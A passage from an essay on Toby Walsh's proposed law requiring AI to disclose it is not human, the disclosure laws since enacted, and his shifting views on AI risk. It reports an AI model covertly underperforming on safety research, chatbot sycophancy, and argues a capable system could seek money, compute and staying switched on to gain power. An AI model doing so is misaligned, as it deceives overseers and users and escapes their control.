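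Online poker is the simplest case, because a player who learns that an opponent is a bot can leave the table. Poker sites already banned bots, which never tire and calculate odds accurately. Walsh thought their weakness was reading opponents, but by 2019 a program called Pluribus could beat top professionals at six-player poker.

Walsh found computer-generated text the hardest case for his proposed law. The Associated Press was already using software to write most of its reports on US company earnings. Walsh wanted to know whether a person had written what he was reading, but admitted that a table of share prices hardly needs a label. A match report might need one, and so might football commentary in an imitation of Lionel Messi's voice. He believed there was a line to draw but did not say where.

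Walsh answered the objection that all this was premature by saying that self-driving cars were nearly here and that people already credited machines with too much, as when his students attributed feelings to a robot dog. He also recalled explaining to a friend how a self-service checkout might recognise fruit by colour and shape, until the friend pointed out a screen behind him where a human operator was doing it. Walsh had mistaken a person's work for a machine's, so a law that makes machines identify themselves would not have caught this hoax.

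The book's version of the law, as Startup Daily quotes it, keeps the ban on bots that pretend to be real people and the warning that a bot is artificial. It adds that deepfakes should be "identified as fake". This is a bigger change than it looks because a picture, unlike a bot, can't produce its own warning. Someone has to label it, and everyone who passes it on has to leave the label in place.

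Walsh's justification had also changed. In 2015 he accepted that society might repeal the law once AI became normal. On Thriving on Overload in 2023, he said people have a basic human right to know whether they are dealing with a person, who deserves kindness and respect, or with a machine that can waste unlimited amounts of their time. Such a right would still apply after people got used to AI.

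### The laws that now exist

Several governments have since adopted parts of the law Walsh proposed. Others have made similar proposals. BuzzFeed News reported that the president of the Allen Institute for AI had argued in the New York Times that an AI system must disclose that it is not human, and that legislators in California and elsewhere had taken up such calls.

| Rule | What it covers | Restricts humanlike design? | Status |
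|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh's 2015 proposal | Any autonomous system, dealing with people or machines | Yes | Proposal |
| California bot law | Online bots that deceive people to make a sale or influence a vote | No | In force since July 2019 |
| California companion-chatbot law | Companion chatbots that could mislead a reasonable person | No | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that interacts with people, deepfakes and some AI-written text | No | Applies since August 2026 |

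California's bot law is narrow. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, it applies only if someone uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, intending to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. It also defines a bot as an automated online account, which doesn't clearly cover a Trump bot that makes phone calls. A broader disclosure bill, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

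Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the companion-chatbot law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. Operators must clearly state that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors. Customer-service bots are exempt, although Walsh's own example in 2023 was a business that has an AI answer the telephone. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that California went beyond disclosure in September 2026 with child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions.

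The European law is the closest to Walsh's proposal. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must ensure people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly or audibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the substance of the transparency duties did not change. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

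Unlike Walsh's law, Article 50 does not cover machines that deal only with other machines, so it would not protect his car-buying bot. It also exempts private individuals. Someone who made the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket for fun today would not have to label it, although the company behind the image generator would have to mark the file.

### Where labels fail

Walsh told the festival audience that ChatGPT now wrote all his business letters. On the podcast he explained that he typed in four points and asked for a polite letter. He chose the points and presumably approved the result, but the machine wrote the sentences. Walsh's 2015 paper doesn't settle whether the recipient should be told, and a great deal of writing is now produced this way. The EU largely avoids the question of who wrote a text by asking who takes responsibility for it. Text on matters of public interest needs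 no label if a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has control over it, although a spell-check doesn't count as review. This is workable, but it wouldn't tell Walsh whether a person had written what he was reading, which is what he said he wanted to know.

It can also be hard to tell whether an online account is run by a bot, a human or both (a "centaur"), as the EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out while California was drafting its bot law. *Regulating Bot Speech* adds that enforcement could expose anonymous speakers, since a person accused of being a bot may have to reveal who they are to disprove it. The draft gave platforms 72 hours to deal with a reported bot. The final law put no duty on platforms, which reduces the risk to anonymous speakers but also leaves fewer people looking for bots.

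Criminals will not label their fakes, and anyone can remove a label. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* therefore proposes requiring the companies that build the models to provide a way to detect their output, so that people can check a suspicious item without relying on whoever sent it. This helps with the large commercial services but much less with models that people run on their own computers. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warns that labelling could backfire, because once people expect fakes to carry a watermark, a fake without one looks genuine.

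In the 2024 talk *Ministry of AI*, Walsh proposed "digital watermarks" that certify real content instead of marking fakes. A phone or camera would attach a record of where a picture came from, later edits would be added to the record, and viewers would see a tick. Removing the record would only make the picture less credible. He compared this with the certificates that let a browser confirm that a bank's website is genuine. Since everyone would need a new phone, he expected a dangerous decade or so before the change was complete. Google's Pixel 10 phone has attached such records to photographs since 2025. However, a certificate shows that a camera took the picture, not that the scene was real, so someone could photograph a fake on a screen and have it certified.

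Some users want machines to seem human. Walsh conceded that interactive fiction might be more engaging if its characters seemed human and, "more controversially", that robots posing as people might make better companions for the elderly, but he thought the reasons against outweighed these benefits. The second part of his law would handle most such cases on its own, because the system identifies itself once and the user can then choose to play along. The first part, on design, would spoil the fiction, and none of the three enacted laws includes it. Without it, however, users have only the notice, which may do little for a lonely person who knows the companion is a machine and becomes attached anyway, as people did to ELIZA.

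A label is also no remedy when deception isn't the main harm. Labelling a deepfake nude as fake, for example, would do little to console the person in it. In a 2026 speech reported by Information Age, Walsh said Australia had needed new laws to criminalise the distribution of such images.

### When nobody planned the deception

In all these cases, a person decides to deceive, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a company gives its bot a human persona. Walsh writes about this kind of deception, but models can also mislead people without anyone asking them to.

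Flattery falls somewhere in between. In the same speech, Walsh said chatbots were "designed to be sycophantic", and described messages from people whose chatbots had told them they had "cracked the code". Designers may want people to enjoy using a chatbot without intending it to endorse delusions. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed training that rewarded answers users had liked. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. A red flag would not have helped in either case, because the people involved already knew they were dealing with an AI.

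## How dangerous Walsh thought AI was, in 2023 and since

When a model misleads people without being told to, it raises on a small scale the fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. That fear was often in the news in the months before *Faking It* came out.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, announced he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics such as Timnit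 Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the researchers who coined "stochastic parrots", had already objected to the March letter because they thought such warnings distracted from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking people's data.

Walsh was closer to the critics. That May, at the Sydney Writers' Festival, he played down the risk of a robot takeover on the UNSW Centre for Ideas panel *Who's Afraid of AI?* "Quite honestly, robots only do what we tell them to do," he said. He worried more about what people would tell them to do, and feared that AI would drive people apart as social media had. He said less about the pause. When the journalist Kerry O'Brien mentioned Elon Musk's call for one, in Griffith University's *Navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Walsh replied that Musk was a great engineer but that regulators should have stopped him from buying Twitter.

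Walsh's own festival talk contained a counterexample to the remark about robots. Earlier that year, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had urged the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Walsh told the audience not to worry, because the program had no real desires and was reflecting what people write on the internet. He may well be right about the desires, but nobody at Microsoft had told the chatbot to say this. A machine can evidently go wrong without wanting anything, and this mistake was harmless because the chatbot could only talk.

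### Intelligence and power

In the same talk, Walsh said that machines would surpass people "certainly before the end of the century", and maybe much sooner. He thought it was conceited to think nothing could be smarter than humans. Our brains run on about 20 watts and can't get much bigger, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but computers have neither limit. Walsh called this "a cause for celebration", since smarter machines could help with climate change and cancer. In 2023, the problem he saw was that people were giving responsibilities to machines that were "not intelligent enough".

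Walsh thought intelligence was overrated, so he wasn't worried that a machine smarter than us would rule us. He said the people who fear intelligent computers tend to be intelligent themselves, and the people in power are often not the most intelligent.

That is true, but "need not" is weak reassurance, and the comparison is poor because presidents and professors differ far less in intelligence than people differ from other animals. Walsh had just told the audience that humans run the planet because we were "the smart ape". Gorillas are much stronger than we are, yet their survival depends on what people decide. Large differences in intelligence seem to matter a great deal to who has power, even if small ones may not settle it.

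Walsh gave a better answer on Thriving on Overload, where he said that cooperation had done more than intelligence to make us the dominant species. If so, a single brilliant machine might not be much of a threat, but machines may also cooperate better than we do. Walsh told O'Brien that his learning German doesn't help anyone else learn it, whereas Tesla can copy what one car has learned to all the others overnight. Thousands of copies of a program that share what they learn are more like a very close-knit organisation than a single brilliant machine.

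The strongest reply to Walsh is that a capable system acting on this scale could gain power by ordinary means. Working in many places at once, it could earn money, persuade people and break into computers. It might not have to seize anything, because companies and governments might hand over more and more of their work. It wouldn't have to hate anyone either, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to pursue them. Walsh told O'Brien that intelligence wasn't itself a problem, because a smarter being would "hopefully" be more thoughtful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we can't count on this, since a system could be extremely good at achieving almost any aim, including a terrible one.

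None of this proves that a machine would win. According to Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the book doesn't settle whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Any such system would at first depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Walsh's point about power is much more convincing as a reason to look at what people let a machine control, as well as how clever it is, than as a reason to celebrate.

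Walsh says both that AI fakes human intelligence and that it will surpass ours. These claims are consistent because a machine can get better results than people without working as they do. Machines that outperform people without understanding what they are doing can still be dangerous, because a system that misses the point of its instructions could do more damage if it is very good at carrying them out.

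### Dangers that need no superintelligence

Walsh told O'Brien that AI raises one really new ethical problem, autonomy, which he described as letting machines act with little or no human oversight. Law and morality need a conscious being to hold responsible, and nobody can punish a machine. Walsh called this an "accountability gap" and would allow autonomy only in limited circumstances where it is clear which people are responsible for the outcome. At the festival he said he wouldn't put an octopus in charge of a machine gun, and that armies shouldn't put an AI in charge of one either.

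His case against autonomous weapons is also about how much power they could give one person. He said that someone who wanted to do great harm used to need an army, and had to persuade the soldiers to go along with it, but that with autonomous weapons one programmer would be enough. There would have to be many of these machines, and they would have to do what they were programmed to do, but they wouldn't have to be smarter than people.

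According to Startup Daily, Walsh warns in the book that we may rely too much on what we imagine AI to be. Australia had recently had a disaster with a far simpler kind of automation, known as Robodebt, which Walsh mentioned in UNSW's *Toby Walsh speaks about managing the human rights impacts of new technologies*, an interview about an earlier stage of his work. The government looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits by comparing their tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. The tax records only gave totals for longer periods, so the program spread the income evenly across the fortnights.

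Suppose a woman was out of work and on benefits for half the year and earned $26,000 in the other half. The program spread her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counted $1,000 in each, including those when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government then claimed she owed it money, and she had to show that she didn't. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, three months before *Faking It* came out.

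Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* points out that the calculation was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. Robodebt is therefore a good example of a machine given too much responsibility, but not of faked intelligence, because nobody mistook the averaging for intelligence. The main problem was the rule people gave the machine, not its lack of intelligence, since a much cleverer program following the same rule would have sent out the same demands.

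According to Books+Publishing (2023), Walsh also uses the book to accuse companies of "ethics-washing", or using ethical language to look more responsible than they are, while governments do little about it. He told the festival panel that Google had kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public because it might say untrue or harmful things, but rushed to announce a chatbot after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. As far as he knew, Google had fixed none of the problems. Friends at technology companies had told him privately that they would welcome more regulation, because competition was forcing them into "a race to the bottom".

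Google's caution was real while it lasted, and the company gave up a head start because of it, so this isn't quite ethics-washing. It is more worrying, because it shows that a company may abandon even a sincere promise when a competitor hasn't made the same one. Walsh's remedy was to enforce existing laws on privacy and product liability, and to add new ones where AI causes new harms. He told O'Brien that fines should be a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, so that even the largest companies would notice them. He was optimistic that good rules would spread, because by his count 17 countries outside Europe had already adopted something like the EU's data-protection law.

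### Decisions to keep for people

Walsh would leave some decisions to people even if machines would decide better. Criminal sentencing is the usual example, and RNZ's *Toby Walsh on the tricky ethical issues AI raises* (2023) lists it among the questions in his previous book, *Machines Behaving Badly*. His argument about accountability applies here. A sentence takes away someone's freedom, so a person should have to justify it and answer for it.

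But human judges' mistakes also harm people. If a machine sentenced people more fairly, keeping human judges would leave some people in prison longer than they deserved. Walsh accepts this kind of reasoning for self-driving cars. He told O'Brien that about 1,000 people a year die on Australian roads, nearly all because of human error, and that autonomous cars could bring that number close to zero within 20 or 30 years. He didn't think the accountability gap was a good enough reason to give that up.

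The best defence of treating the two cases differently is that everyone agrees fewer road deaths are better, but people disagree about how much a sentence should punish, deter or rehabilitate. Someone has to choose between these aims before a machine can be better at achieving them. That is a good reason for people to set the aims and hear appeals, but a weaker reason for them to decide every case.

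### The year 2062

Walsh's best-known forecast comes from a survey. He told Baku magazine that he had asked 300 colleagues when machines would be as smart as humans, and that the median answer was 2062. He made that year the title of his 2018 book, partly because it is when his daughter will reach the age he was then.

Because 2062 was the median estimate, about half of Walsh's colleagues expected AI to match human intelligence sooner. Julia Jackson mistook the date for a minimum in a 2023 review of *Faking It* for the bookseller Readings, where she took Walsh to be arguing that AI would not reach that level until 2062 at the earliest. That is hard to reconcile with his remark at the festival that it might come much sooner than the end of the century.

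Forecasters now give much earlier dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was the project's own estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Even the researcher Ege Erdil, who is far more cautious, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month. Both forecasts set a higher standard than matching human intelligence, so they differ from Walsh's survey by even more than the dates suggest.

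His colleagues answered before large language models existed in anything like their present form, which is a good reason to give their median little weight today. AI researchers have also been wrong in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. Walsh reminded the festival panel that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference expected significant progress in a single summer.

### *God AI* and the statements of 2026

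Public discussion of extinction has died down since 2023, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), but Walsh has discussed it more. His book *God AI*, which Unity Books lists as published on 1 September 2026, is about what happens if machines become smarter than us. Walsh thinks people are right to worry that AI could end all human life, according to a review in The Point by Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank.

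Walsh's view of what machines will be able to do has changed much less. Browne reports that Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime, which is close to what he said in 2023. He still thinks that AI's promoters overrate intelligence and neglect power. In 2023 this was his reason for not worrying, but it now appears in a book about extinction. Walsh also says that corporations are superintelligent entities we have already created, since Apple can make an iPhone and no individual could make one from scratch.

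The comparison is good but not very comforting. Corporations are made up of people, who can refuse to do things, and governments set their rules. Even so, Facebook had spent years resisting an Australian lawsuit over its use of people's data by arguing that it didn't operate in the country, Walsh told O'Brien in 2023. Governments might find it even harder to control an AI with no human staff.

Browne liked the book but thought its longest chapter, on threats to human existence, was its weakest. It covers remote possibilities such as cobalt bombs, and he wanted more on war, famine and disease, which could kill billions without wiping us out. He also objected to Walsh's treatment of other people who fear extinction, whom Walsh links to a group of overlapping ideologies and describes as "white male geeks". Browne asked why their fears are wrong if Walsh's own are credible. His objection is fair,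 because describing the people who hold a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. It also applies to Walsh's remark in 2023 that intelligent people think too highly of intelligence.

By 2026, Walsh took present-day AI more seriously as a tool. In an August interview in the Walsroder Zeitung (*KI-Experte Toby Walsh*), he said that it helps him survey the scientific literature and prove results, and that researchers who don't use it won't be able to compete. He compared them to astronomers who decline to use the largest telescope. He doesn't let it write his speeches, though, because "writing is thinking".

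His main complaints, about companies and the governments that fail to regulate them, have hardly changed. In a speech in February he spoke of AI's "boom and doom", and said the world was repeating the mistakes it had made with social media, as he had warned in 2023. Information Age reports that he was outraged by the case of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. Walsh accused the company of removing safeguards from ChatGPT to keep people using it. He also criticised the Australian government for abandoning plans for dedicated AI laws and a permanent board of expert advisers.

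In July, SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* quoted him on an OpenAI experiment that had gone wrong. He called the developments "troubling" because current models were good at finding flaws in software and could help criminals exploit them. He said the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to find out what was happening, and he wanted tougher controls. This view differs considerably from the claim that robots only do what we tell them to do, though he still wants to regulate the companies.

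OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI on 6 October. Altman did not attend. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat of the breaches. The next day Walsh wrote in the Guardian that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't sent the committee any questions (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Walsh had said in February that the government had ignored almost all of his private advice, and that from then on he would give it in public.
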